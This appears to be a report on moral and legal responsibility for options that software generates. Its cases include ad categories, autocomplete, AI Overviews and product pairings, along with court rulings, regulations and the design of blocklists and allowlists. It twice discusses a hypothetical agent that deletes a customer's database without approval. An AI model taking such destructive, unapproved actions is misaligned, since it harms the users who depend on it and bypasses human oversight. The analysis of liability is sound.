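Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators relied on the level in a different tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times was reporting that human error was mainly to blame. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But other people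 had designed the control room, and the managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had kept the reactor running.

Menus have operators like these. Facebook called the approval of its "white genocide" category a mistake, which directs attention to a reviewer and away from whoever decided how many terms a reviewer should get through in a day. A user who sees 85 approval prompts a day and clicks "Allow" on the wrong one can be blamed in much the same way. Some companies may even find it convenient to have a person click a button, because they can blame that person when something goes wrong.

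### Four kinds of responsibility

Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* argues that responsibility is a flexible process that can take in new technology. Tigard thinks that pessimists, who want to restrict AI because of the responsibility gap, and optimists, who want to bridge it, are both wrong to assume that it exists. Tigard's *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021) starts from the observation that when something harms people, they get upset and demand reasons, and that those demands help to establish who is responsible.

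This works only if somebody has to reply. *Find the Gap* (2024) argues that even the people inside an automated system are often cut off from those it harms, and so never face their questions. When ProPublica asked Facebook when it had added the antisemitic categories, a spokesman didn't answer. Still, Tigard is right that responsibility involves more than deciding whom to blame. For generated options, it helps to separate four things.

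| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | When someone has it |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Resentment, criticism or punishment | They chose the harm, or carelessly failed to foresee or prevent it |
| Duty to explain | Telling people how the harm happened and what precautions were in place | They helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against it |
| Duty to repair | Removing the entry, apologising, making good the loss | As for explaining, or they have agreed to take it on |
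| Duty to prevent | Making a similar harm less likely | They can change the menu or its generator and have reason to know of the danger |

The duty to explain combines what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call moral and public accountability, and the duty to prevent is what they call active responsibility. They discuss compensation mainly as one of the purposes of blame. Repair deserves its own row because people can owe it without being at fault. Kiener takes the argument for this from the legal philosopher John Gardner: when someone fails to do what they had reason to do, that reason still applies, and they should do the next best thing. For example, a parent who couldn't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise.

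The last three kinds don't require anyone to have known about the entry in advance, so a company can have all three duties even when no employee is to blame. A company that generates its menu automatically saves the money it would have spent on having people write and read it, so it can reasonably be asked to repair the harm when that goes wrong, though this may seem unfair to people who are blameless. People can also volunteer to take responsibility. Nyholm and Lang (2023) argue that those who use opaque medical AI should take on some responsibility for things that are not strictly their fault, and Sandberg did something similar when she called Facebook's hateful categories a failure "on our part".

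### Three cases

Facebook's two-person category "How to burn jews" is an example of an entry nobody saw. No employee is to blame for the phrase itself. Whoever connected the profile fields to the advertising menu without a check may be to blame for that, depending on what they knew and whether anyone had warned them, which outsiders can't tell. Facebook's other duties don't depend on whether that person is to blame. It could explain how profile text became a category without knowing who had typed the text. It owed Jewish people an apology, and only Facebook could stop the software from producing more such categories.

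Suppose an employee ticks "select all" on 10,000 rows and publishes them unread, including a vile one. *Owning Decisions* (2024) notes that we normally hold people to account only if they knew what they were doing and had control over it. The employee knew they were publishing rows they hadn't read. At two seconds a row, reading them all would have taken about five and a half hours. If the employee had a day for the job and did something else instead, they are to blame. If their manager had allowed half an hour, most of the blame belongs to the manager, and an employee who is blamed anyway becomes a crumple zone, absorbing blame for something they had little control over. Either way, the employee can explain only why they approved the batch, so whoever runs the generator has to explain how the row came to exist. The company is responsible for repairing the harm, and the manager is mainly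 responsible for preventing a repetition, because the manager decides how long reviewers get.

In the last case, an agent deletes a customer's database because the server's developer expected the host to ask for approval and the host's developer expected the server to ask. Neither developer is excused by the fact that the other's check would have been enough. If the user would have refused, the database would have been saved had either program asked, so the deletion depended on each developer's omission. Kiener draws a comparison with two assassins whose bullets kill only in combination. Neither can escape responsibility by pointing to the other, although philosophers disagree about whether each is more or less responsible than an assassin whose bullet would have killed alone.

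How much blame each developer deserves depends on what they had reason to believe. The specification gives a server developer some reason to expect the host to ask for approval, but most of the hosts that Yao and colleagues examined had no approval step by default, and checking a few would have shown this. A host developer who checked a few popular servers would have found that most deleted things without asking. Both developers have had less excuse since those findings appeared in November 2026.

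Of the three parties, only the company that connected the two programs can fully explain to the customer what happened, because each developer knows only one of them. The company also holds the backups, so it should restore the data first and argue with the developers about the cost afterwards. Both developers have a duty to prevent another deletion, and neither can leave this to the other unless they have agreed who will ask.

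## When does the law hold a company liable for options its software generated?

A court can order a company to remove an option, or to pay for the harm the option caused, without finding anyone morally to blame. But it needs a legal ground, and many vile options are lawful. Americans can generally sell shirts with offensive slogans, for example. Companies get into legal trouble when an option defames someone, helps to injure someone, discriminates, or breaks a regulator's rules. They often argue that software produced the option and nobody chose it. Courts have been considering that argument since about 2010, mostly in cases about autocomplete.

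### The German autocomplete case

In May 2010 a German businessman, known in the judgments as R.S., noticed that Google suggested "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud) after his name. He and the company he ran, which sold food supplements and cosmetics, sued Google. He said that he had no connection with Scientology, that nobody had investigated him for fraud, and that none of the search results linked him to either.

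Two courts in Cologne rejected the claim. The appeal court reasoned that a suggestion means only that other people have searched for those words, or that the words appear on linked pages. Because that was true, the court held, R.S. had to put up with it. In May 2013 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, rejected this defence that suggestions merely reflect what users do.

In *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013), the judges of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) noted that users expect a suggestion to relate to the name they typed. Google designs its suggestions to be useful because useful suggestions attract users, and users attract advertisers. Someone who saw the two suggestions for R.S. would therefore gather that he had a real connection with Scientology or fraud. The judges had to assume at that stage that he had none.

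Later accounts disagree about whose content Google's autocomplete suggestions were. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) groups autocomplete with ordinary search results, where Google only makes other people's content findable. WILMap's *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*, a summary in a Stanford database, describes Google as a creator of content. The judgment supports WILMap. The court reasoned that the suggestions were Google's "own" content because Google's program, not a third party, had joined the words. Google therefore couldn't use the exemption for companies that merely store what others have written.

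That didn't make Google liable for every bad suggestion. The judges considered writing and running the software a lawful business, and thought Google could be at fault only for failing to take reasonable precautions. They thought checking every suggestion in advance would make the feature impossible or unreasonably hard to run, but accepted that some material, such as child pornography, might require a filter. Matzneller (2013), in *Federal Supreme Court Rules on Google “Autocomplete” Suggestions*, writes that under the ruling Google normally becomes liable only once it knows of a violation, and that after a complaint it must also prevent further ones.

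Under notice-based liability, a company can let its search engine show a defamatory suggestion for a year and owe the victim nothing, as long as nobody has told the company about it.

The case went back to the appeal court in Cologne, which had to decide whether Google had responded properly to complaints about the two suggestions its program had produced. In April 2014, R.S. won an order against "Scientology" because Google had at first refused to remove it after a complaint. He lost on "fraud" because Google had removed it promptly once it knew of the objection. He received no compensation.

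### Why a Munich court went further

An AI Overview is a short text that a language model writes and Google places above its search results. In January 2026, people who searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 together with the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam) saw overviews that began with "Yes". The overviews described the company as known for dubious practices, listed the features of the supposed scam and advised victims. The publisher and a subsidiary sued, and on 28 May LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, banned Google from repeating most of the claims.

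The publishers told the court that Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "Betrugsmasche" ("scam") after the company's name, and Google didn't dispute this. Google's software had therefore supplied both the accusatory question and the false answer, but the court ruled only on the answer.

Google relied on the 2013 ruling and on a similar one from 2018 about search results. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* sets out why the court thought they didn't apply:

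- The overviews used their own words and structure, whereas a results page shows links and extracts.
- They made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The source they listed first, a law firm's warning about other companies, never mentioned either publisher.
- The publishers couldn't sue the owners of those pages, who had never made the claims. If they couldn't effectively sue Google either, they would have no remedy.

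The court added that Google could check an overview against the pages it was based on without contacting their owners. People also don't need overviews to use the internet, since ordinary links already make it searchable.

Google replied that users know AI can be unreliable and that they can follow the links. The court compared the overviews to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without opening the paper. A publisher is liable for a false front-page statement that makes sense by itself, even though readers could have looked further. The court also observed that an overview would be little use if everyone had to check it.

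Several of these reasons apply to autocomplete too. The Federal Court of Justice had already found in 2013 that a suggestion was Google's own content. R.S. could hardly have sued the thousands of strangers whose searches produced it, and people can search well without suggestions. The most convincing difference is how easily Google can check the output. It can compare an overview with its sources, but to check "fraud" after a man's name, it would have to find out whether he was a fraudster. If the Munich court is right about the rest, the 2013 rule depends heavily on suggestions being hard to check, and language models have since made checking them easier.

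The court also left open whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only when someone complains, because the publishers had complained. Their lawyers wrote on 2 February. Google answered the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days later a search still produced a similar text. The court did reject Google's argument that it had to act only on obvious violations.

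According to So, Google planned to appeal and said the case was about "specific and narrow errors". No appeal ruling had emerged by early December 2026.

### German courts still disagree

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, Vetrugno sees German courts converging on the view that companies are responsible for what their AI writes. He cites a Hamburg ruling about something a chatbot made up and a Hamm ruling under unfair competition law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may settle the matter. He also cites a Frankfurt court that accepted in 2025 that Google could be liable for a false AI overview, although PPC Land notes that the court dismissed the claim because the overview wasn't false.

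But four days after the Munich decision, LG Berlin II (2026) took the opposite view. A perfume distributor had objected to AI texts that listed cheap imitations of its brands. The Berlin court thought an ordinary user would see such a text as a new format for search results, not as Google's own content. It also found that Google didn't control the text's content, because that depended on what other people had published.

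Some of the disagreement comes from the law involved. The Berlin case was about trade marks, so the court had to decide whether Google had used the brand names in its own commercial communication. The distributor also said it wasn't accusing Google of ignoring a complaint. But the two courts contradict each other on whether a company controls what its model writes. The Munich court's answer is more persuasive where the model has invented something, since no outside page determined the content, while the Berlin court's is more plausible where the model accurately repeats what shops advertise.

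A case from Aachen was easier. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes how Google's AI Mode, a feature that answers questions at length, confused a hospital doctor with another professor and attributed the other man's criminal conviction to him. The doctor complained the day he found out, Google replied that it would do nothing, and the court banned the false answers. Because Google had received a clear complaint, even the 2013 rule would have given the doctor a strong case.

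### Autocomplete in other countries

Austria's Supreme Court agreed with its German counterpart that suggestions are the search engine's own content, and held that the company is responsible for the algorithm it developed (OGH, 2016). A Milan court had reached a similar result in 2011, when it ordered Google to stop suggesting the Italian words for "fraud" and "fraudster" after a businessman's name.

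In France, the argument that nobody chose the suggestion succeeded. French judges had ruled against Google in several cases, including the 2010 case about a training company and the word "scam". But in June 2013, five weeks after the German ruling, the Court of Cassation overturned a decision in favour of an insurance firm whose name had prompted the suggestion "crook". The court reasoned that Google had not intended to express the insult, because the process was automatic and its results were unpredictable. The German judges hadn't needed to find intent, because German law allows courts to order an end to a violation without proof of fault.

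In April 2013 the Tokyo District Court ordered Google to stop showing suggestions that linked a man with crimes and to pay him 300,000 yen. The Tokyo High Court reversed the decision in January 2014.

In *Trkulja v Google* (2018), Australia's High Court considered a claim by a Melbourne man. Searching Google for his name brought up suggestions about criminals and pictures of him among gangland figures. A lower court had thrown out his claim before trial. The High Court let it continue because an ordinary user might gather from this material that he was a criminal too. It didn't decide whether Google was liable.

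### Section 230

American companies have a defence that was not available in these courts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory review, the victim can sue the user but generally not the site, even if the site has ignored a complaint. The protection doesn't cover content that the site itself created or developed "in whole or in part".

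The leading case on menus is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 2008. Roommates.com matched people who had rooms with people who needed them. Before using the site, members had to select from menus their sex, sexual orientation and whether children would live with them. They also stated what they wanted in a flatmate. Two housing groups argued that this broke anti-discrimination laws. The company replied that its members had supplied the answers.

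The court held that the company had helped develop those answers, because it wrote the questions, limited the possible replies and made people choose one. The company then used the replies to decide which listings each member could see. Under the court's test, a site loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

Some members also wrote bluntly discriminatory things in the site's empty box for additional comments. The company kept its immunity for those comments because it had neither asked for them nor suggested what to write. The court contrasted the compulsory menus with "neutral tools", such as a general search engine, which people can use for lawful or unlawful purposes.

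A company that loses immunity can still win the case. Four years after Roommates.com lost its immunity, the same court ruled in its favour because the housing laws didn't cover people's choice of flatmates.

### When software writes the menu

Employees at Roommates.com had written its menus, which made authorship easy to establish. In *Goddard v. Google* (2009), a federal court in California considered a menu written by software. Google's keyword tool suggested "free ringtone" to advertisers who typed "ringtone", and the claimant argued that this encouraged fraudulent advertisements for phone services that weren't free. The court called the tool neutral because advertisers could accept or reject its suggestions.

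On that reasoning, a company might keep its immunity for almost any generated option, since users can usually decline it. A tool can be "neutral" in this sense, treating different words alike, and still produce harmful output. The racist suggestions that a similar Google tool gave BuzzFeed News in 2017 would have passed the same test.

The Ninth Circuit was less favorable to the company in *Vargas v. Facebook* (2023). The claimants said that Facebook's menus had let housing advertisers exclude people by characteristics such as race and sex. The court let the claim proceed because Facebook had created the categories and the targeting tools, which made it a co-developer and not merely a publisher. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned categories that Facebook had apparently meant to offer.

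Facebook's "Jew hater" category falls between the two situations in *Roommates.com*. Users typed the words into an open profile field, which resembles the comments box in that case, but no user asked Facebook to offer them to advertisers as an option. A court could reasonably emphasise either fact. But immunity would matter only if someone had a legal claim, and offering advertisers a hateful audience is not obviously illegal in the United States.

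Facebook's software also turned what users typed into pages. In 2019 the Associated Press reported that Facebook had automatically generated business pages for al-Qaida and other extremist groups. A whistleblower complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that Facebook had misled investors about how well it removed such material. The complaint didn't test Section 230. If it had, Facebook could have argued that users had supplied the names, and an opponent could have answered that only Facebook had turned them into pages.

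American courts also disagree about whether companies are liable for recommending content that users themselves created. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), an appeals court in New York protected Facebook from liability for software that matched people with posts and other users. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), an appeals court in Philadelphia treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own expression. TikTok had shown a ten-year-old girl a video of a dangerous challenge, and she died attempting it. The judges agreed that TikTok hadn't made the video but said it had chosen to show it to her.

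Section 230 is less likely to protect a chatbot's suggested follow-up question, because often no other person provided it. During a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law wouldn't protect content that AI generates. His remark fits the wording of the statute, though it wasn't a ruling.

### The Amazon suits

The clearest American ruling on dangerous product pairings came on 19 February 2026, when Washington State's Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit against Amazon to proceed. Four people aged between 17 and 27 had killed themselves with a chemical bought from Amazon, and their families sued. Halverson (2026), in *WA Supreme Court rules lawsuit against Amazon ‘suicide kits’ can proceed*, counted at least ten such suits since 2022.

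The families also alleged that Amazon's search box suggested adding the word "suicide" when someone typed the chemical's name. If so, the systems behind the product pairings and the search suggestions had both learned to associate the chemical with suicide.

An appeal court had dismissed the claims, reasoning that suicide is a voluntary act that breaks the legal link between the seller's conduct and the death. Justice Whitener (2026), in *Ruth Scott et al. v. Amazon.com, Inc.*, rejected that as a general rule. The main opinion held that Amazon has a duty to take reasonable care to avoid the foreseeable consequences of its sales. A jury must decide whether these deaths were foreseeable.

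Courts assume at this early stage that the claimants' allegations are true. Nobody has proved them yet, and Amazon can still defend itself at trial. The decision also helps other families, because it allowed a similar case before the Ninth Circuit to proceed (Courthouse News, 2026).

Much of the dispute will probably be about what Amazon knew and when. The families say that bereaved parents told its customer service staff about such deaths as early as 2018, before any of these four. The US Food and Drug Administration wrote to Amazon in March 2021, after three of the four had died. A letter from members of Congress, which the families also cite, came in 2022, too late to warn Amazon about any of them. The early complaints may therefore matter most, if the families can show that someone with authority should have acted on them.

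Amazon argued that there was no principled way to decide how often customers must misuse a product before a shop has to stop selling it. If a single report were enough, shops would risk a lawsuit over nearly everything. That worry is fair for kitchen knives and painkillers but weaker here, because the families say the chemical had no ordinary household use in so pure a form. The court replied in its main opinion that it was deciding only whether the case could continue.

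The main opinion mentions the pairings as one of several practices that allegedly increased the danger. Justice González, who agreed with the result, gave them far more weight in a separate opinion. He wrote that Amazon created the algorithm to sell more products, and he saw no difference between these recommendations and putting the same goods together on a shelf. He thought that if the families prove their case, a jury could find Amazon's conduct reckless or even intentional, not just careless.

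Comparing Amazon's software to a shop assistant who arranges a shelf works well for the effect on customers, who see the products together either way. It works less well for intent, because the assistant has seen what is on the shelf, while software can pair products before anyone at Amazon notices. That difference largely disappears once staff know about the pairing and leave it in place.

The main opinion doesn't discuss Section 230, whose immunity would fit these claims poorly anyway. Amazon was selling goods, and its customers made purchases but didn't recommend buying the products together.

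### Duties that apply before anyone complains

Lawsuits usually come after someone has suffered harm, but European and British legislators have added duties that apply before any harm occurs, whether or not anyone decided to offer a particular option.

The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. The ban applies whether an employee or a program created the audience. Campaigners complained that membership of a LinkedIn group could reveal sensitive data, and the European Commission asked the company about it. In 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by the groups they had joined.

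The ban applies only to platforms that publish users' content, such as social networks and marketplaces. An advertising exchange like Xandr, which sold audiences for use across the web, isn't obviously one of these. However, the EU's general data protection law also restricts the use of such data.

The Act requires more from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the serious risks that their services create, including those from their recommendation and advertising systems. They must do this at least once a year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must then reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover.

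This duty applies to the system that generates the options rather than to each option. If it had existed in 2017, Facebook would have had to assess how it used profile text in advertising, but not to find every hateful term, because the Act also rules out any general obligation to monitor what users post.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 works in a similar way for children. Services that children are likely to use must assess how their features and algorithms might lead a child to harmful material, and take proportionate steps to prevent it. Ofcom's codes of practice, in force since July 2025, describe those steps. In its code for large search engines, Ofcom recommends that companies let users report harmful suggestions, and that they stop showing the ones that clearly lead to such material.

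Companies may protect children in other ways if these work as well. If TikTok's search suggestions lead 13-year-olds to pornography, Ofcom would have to show that TikTok's assessment or precautions fell short, but not that an employee approved the suggestions. The largest possible fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

### Blaming the agent

A 2024 case in British Columbia concerned an Air Canada chatbot that had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The airline went beyond arguing that nobody chose the harm and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

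Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If an agent deletes a customer's database, for example, the company that used it can't simply answer that the agent acted by itself.

The company can still argue that it took reasonable care or that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. AB 316 therefore removes only part of the responsibility-gap defence. It also covers only systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, so it might not apply to a script that joins words together, like the one behind the "Keep Calm" shirts.

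A new EU Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Manufacturers are liable for damage caused by a defect even if they weren't careless. Damage includes the destruction of data, unless the data is used for professional purposes. A family might therefore have a claim if an agent erased their photographs. A business that lost its customer records would have to rely on its contract or on negligence law, and software contracts often limit what the supplier must pay.

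### Four triggers compared

These rules differ mainly in what has to happen before a company is liable.

| Trigger | What makes the company liable | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Someone reports the option and the company doesn't deal with it properly | The 2013 German ruling | The victim has no claim for harm done before the complaint |
| Authorship | The company's software made the statement | The Munich ruling | Courts disagree about when software's output is the company's own |
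| Foreseeability | The company should have expected the harm and didn't take reasonable care | The Washington suits | Nobody knows how much warning is enough until a court decides |
| Failure to assess | The company didn't study its system's risks or reduce them | The EU and British Acts | The strictest duties cover few companies, and victims may get nothing |

Suppose a search engine starts suggesting "harbour bakery rats" on Monday, and the bakery complains on Friday. Under a notice rule, the company is liable only if it fails to remove the suggestion after the complaint. If the law treats the company as the author of the suggestion and that is enough for liability, it may be liable from Monday. Under a foreseeability rule, liability from Monday depends on whether the company had good reason to expect such rumours, perhaps because people had planted them about other small businesses. A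 regulator could act before Monday if the company had never assessed its suggestions, but a fine would not make up for the bakery's lost business.

Courts often combine the triggers. The Munich court relied on authorship but also cited the publishers' complaints, and the families suing Amazon hope to prove foreseeability largely by showing that people had warned the company.

A pure notice rule also gives companies a reason not to check the options their software generates. A company has to act on any harmful ones it finds, but if it never checks, it can wait for complaints. A duty to assess risks reverses this incentive by making it a violation not to check. But the EU's version applies only to services with tens of millions of users, so a firm the size of Solid Gold Bomb could still put 10 million unread designs on sale without assessing the risks first.

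## How can an organisation approve, record and own options it did not write?

Even a small company that no regulator will inspect can decide in advance which options its generator may offer, record where each one came from, and put someone in charge of them all.

### Ways to limit a generator

A company can use a blocklist of forbidden entries or an allowlist of approved ones. It can keep an entry off the menu until enough people have typed it, searched for it or bought it. It can have employees approve each new entry; unlike an allowlist, this leaves existing entries in place. It can also switch the generator off, either completely or for certain subjects and users.

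| Limit | Known failures it would have stopped | Failures it would have missed | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | "Keep Calm and Rape a Lot" | "Keep Calm and Hit Her" | Harmless entries that contain a forbidden word |
| Allowlist | "Jew hater", and the helpdesk agent's delete_ticket | Anything approved by mistake | Most rare but useful entries |
| Minimum number of users | "How to burn jews" (two people) | "White genocide conspiracy theory" (168,000 people) | Small employers and obscure subjects |
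| Approval of new entries | Most of the hateful profile terms | "White genocide conspiracy theory", which a reviewer accepted | Staff time, and useful entries stuck in the queue |
| Switching off | Everything that the generator made | The same harm from another feature | Every useful entry |

Choosing a minimum audience size is hard. ProPublica's *Facebook Enabled Advertisers to Reach ‘Jew Haters’* (2017) names six antisemitic or Nazi categories built from profile text, with audiences of one, two, 15, 2,274, 2,449 and 3,194 people. A minimum of 20 would have removed three of them. Removing all six would have taken a minimum of 3,195, which would also have removed most employers. A minimum makes no sense for an agent's tools, because a tool that deletes tickets is just as dangerous when it is widely used.

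A minimum audience size does more to protect privacy. Foursquare, which sells audiences based on the places people visit, left out groups so small that an advertiser might identify someone in them, according to Digiday's *In the wake of scandals, platforms are policing audience segmentation*.

Foursquare also had a committee of engineers, lawyers, and product and sales staff review every audience before it let advertisers pick their own in January 2019. The company removed audiences made up of visitors to gun stores and strip clubs, kept broader groups such as "road trippers", and launched with 450 audiences. If four people spent three minutes each on every audience, the review would take 90 hours of staff time. At that pace, reviewing Facebook's 3 million profile terms would take 600,000 hours, or about 300 years of one person's work. Foursquare's committee could review every audience because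 the company had chosen to offer so few. Digiday describes the review but doesn't mention any outside test of the results.

An allowlist takes less work if the company starts with the options customers use most. Reviewing the roughly 5,000 terms Facebook restored in 2017 would have taken one person about two weeks, at a minute each. Advertisers lost more than 99.8 percent of the terms, but presumably a much smaller share of those they had been using. Dunn gives no figure for the share in use.

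An allowlist is the best choice for the helpdesk agent because the administrator can add a missing tool in a minute. An advertising platform can't respond that quickly to every customer who needs an obscure category that isn't on the list.

Switching a generator off takes almost no staff time, so it suits an emergency. Leaving it off can also be a sensible permanent rule for part of a menu. For example, TikTok could stop suggesting searches to accounts registered to 13-year-olds, who could still type their own.

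### Google's blocklist

Blocklists take little work and leave most options available, but they can both miss hateful entries and remove harmless ones. The Markup documented this at Google, where advertisers could enter a phrase and get a list of YouTube videos and channels to advertise on.

The Markup's *How We Discovered Google's Hate Blocklist for Ad Placements on YouTube* (2021) describes how reporters searched for 86 hateful slogans, groups and memes in November 2020. An advertiser saw the same empty page whether Google had blocked a phrase or had no matching videos, but the data behind the page differed. Random letters returned labels with nothing under them, while blocked phrases such as "terrorist recruitment" returned no labels.

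The Markup's reporters used the same method on 62 social and racial justice terms, chosen from suggestions by four advocacy groups. Their results include three terms that Google had only partly blocked (*How We Discovered Google's Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements*, 2021).

| | Blocked in November 2020 | Blocked after The Markup contacted Google |
|---|---|---|
| 86 hate terms | 28 (33%) | 83 (97%) |
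| 62 social and racial justice terms | 20 (32%) | 52 (84%) |

At first, Google blocked "Black Lives Matter" and allowed "White lives matter", and across the two lists it was no more likely to block a hateful phrase than one about justice. The lists were short and hand-picked, so the similar block rates are partly luck, but a working blocklist should still block hateful phrases at a much higher rate.

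The blocks were also easy to avoid. Google had blocked 17 hateful phrases of more than one word, but ten of them worked normally once the reporters removed the spaces. Google blocked "White nationalist" but not "White nationalists". The Markup (2021) reported that Google later closed these loopholes for every term except "Whitepill".

Google could have matched words more loosely, as it did with "sex", when it rejected any search containing those three letters in a row. Under that rule, it would reject "Essex" too. Google also rejected every phrase on The Markup's list that included the word "Muslim", so advertisers could search for "Christian fashion" but not "Muslim fashion". They could still search for the anti-Muslim phrase "White sharia".

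Google left the harmless phrases blocked after The Markup pointed them out. It also blocked the hateful ones that the reporters had named, along with 32 more terms from the justice list, including "Black excellence". While the reporters were still interviewing experts, it began to block "fashion" combined with each of the four religions they had checked. This treated the religions consistently but made the over-blocking worse. The 97 percent in the table isn't much of a test, because the reporters had shown Google their list.

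The Markup's *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* (2021) identified some of the people the block harmed. The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's wanted to advertise to viewers of videos about the movement, and its digital marketing manager complained that the block "handcuffs us". Google shares advertising revenue with many of the videos' creators, so they may have lost money, though nobody outside Google could work out how much.

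Google had a reason to be careful, since a hostile advertiser could use the same phrases to put insulting advertisements on those videos. Its spokesman wouldn't say whether the company had any record of that happening.

Google made its new blocks look the same as the response to random letters, so outsiders can no longer repeat the test. An advertiser who sees an empty page also has no reason to complain about a mistaken block. A short notice that Google had blocked the phrase would fix that, though it would also help people trying to get around the list.

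### Removing a category but not its audience

An accurate list may still fail if another entry reaches the same people. Meta announced in *Updating Meta's Detailed Targeting options starting January 19, 2022* (Chen, 2021) that it would remove some of the interests that Facebook advertisers could choose, covering sensitive subjects such as race, religion, health, politics and sexual orientation. The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove "Sensitive" Ads. Here's What It Left Behind* (2022) tested what advertisers could still do.

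The reporters began collecting sensitive interests in late October 2021, before Facebook had removed any. Some came from Citizen Browser, a national panel of Facebook users who shared their data with The Markup. Others came from Facebook's advertising tool. When the reporters typed in "African American culture", for instance, it recommended "BET" (Black Entertainment Television) and "Essence (magazine)".

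They then used the tool's estimates of audience size to measure how far two interests overlapped. For example, if 10 million people are interested in one subject, 4 million in another, and 10.5 million in at least one of them, then 10 + 4 − 10.5 = 3.5 million are interested in both. At the end of January 2022 the reporters searched for all the interests again to see which were no longer there.

| Interest that Facebook removed | Interest still on offer | Overlap |
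|---|---|---|
| BET | BET Hip Hop Awards | 99% |
| Fox News Channel | Judge Jeanine Pirro, a Fox presenter | 86% of the people interested in Pirro |
| Gay pride | RuPaul's Drag Race | More than 13 million people |
| Hispanic culture | Spanish language | Not given |
| Diabetes mellitus awareness | Sugar substitute | Not given |

The Markup published pairs like these but no overall rate, so the share of sensitive audiences that advertisers could still reach is unknown. The 86 percent is the share of people interested in Pirro who were also interested in Fox, not the share of Fox's audience that her name reached. If 20 million people had been interested in Fox and 2 million in Pirro, her name would have reached 1.72 million of the Fox group, or less than 9 percent. An advertiser would have had to add other presenters to reach the rest.

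The Markup also learned from the panel which companies were using the substitutes. Starbucks advertised a pistachio latte to people interested in "Contemporary R&B", "telenovela", "Spanish language" and "K-pop". The genealogy company Ancestry used "BET Hip Hop Awards" and "Afrobeat", among others. The Babylon Bee, a conservative satire site, used Pirro's name, and the medical device company Medtronic promoted an insulin pen to people interested in "Sugar substitute". Facebook advertised its own groups to people interested in "Vibe (magazine)", which The Markup considered a substitute for the removed interests that reached Black audiences. These examples come from one panel, so they can't show how common the practice was.

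Some of the substitutes are cruder than others. Many K-pop fans aren't Asian, and many people who buy sweeteners are just on a diet. It is also hard to see who a coffee advertisement would harm, but choosing the same interests for a job advertisement could keep people out of work.

Facebook had started removing interests less than two weeks before the January search, so it may not have finished by then. But The Markup reported that this sort of targeting was still possible more than three months after the change. Facebook removed several of the substitutes only when the reporters asked about them.

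The removals did inconvenience people with good intentions. Graham Mudd, a Meta vice president quoted by NDTV, acknowledged that the removals might hurt some businesses and organisations. SMASH Labs, a medical research group, had been using "LGBT culture" to find gay and bisexual men for its studies, and switched to "RuPaul's Drag Race". Its recruitment consultant, Daniel Carr, told The Markup that the change had made the work more complicated but had "not actually changed anything", and recruitment held steady.

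Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) also found that political campaigns had spent millions of dollars on substitutes for advertising interests that Facebook had removed. This is a reason to use a short allowlist, which would leave fewer substitutes to choose from, although even a bland interest can be a good guide to someone's race or politics.

Removing an option ends the harm if the harm is in the words, as when an advertising tool proposes "How to burn jews". It doesn't stop a landlord who wants to avoid Black tenants and can use another category as a substitute for race. The Markup's *Facebook Got Rid of Racial Ad Categories. Or Did It?* (2021) reports that Facebook withdrew "ethnic affinity" categories from certain kinds of advertisement after 2016 and "multicultural affinity" in 2020, yet advertisers were still using many such substitutes. To prevent that harm, a company has to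 check who sees the advertisements as well as which categories it offers.

### What a record should contain

A provenance record documents an option's history. It should give the option's source, the rule that made it and that rule's version, the date the system first offered it, who approved it, how people have used it, and any later changes. The table shows how much of this is publicly known about Facebook's "Jew hater" category.

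| Field | What is public | What is blank |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Text that users typed into their profiles, apparently as a field of study | When the first person typed it |
| Rule and version | Software turned profile entries into advertising categories | The version, and whether any filter checked the text |
| First offered | Advertisers could buy it in September 2017 | The date |
| Approver | Nothing | Whether anyone approved it, and who |
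| Uses | ProPublica's three advertisements | The other advertisers, their dates and their spending |
| Changes | Facebook removed it after ProPublica asked about it | Who removed it, and on which day |

Facebook could probably have filled in more of this. Its spokesman told ProPublica that the company had checked and found that use of these audiences was "not common or widespread", so some record of use must have existed. But ProPublica noted that Facebook didn't identify the advertisers. The company's changelog for developers, *Removal of Self-Reported Terms for Ads Targeting* (2017), dates the withdrawal of more than 3 million terms only to "the week of September 10".

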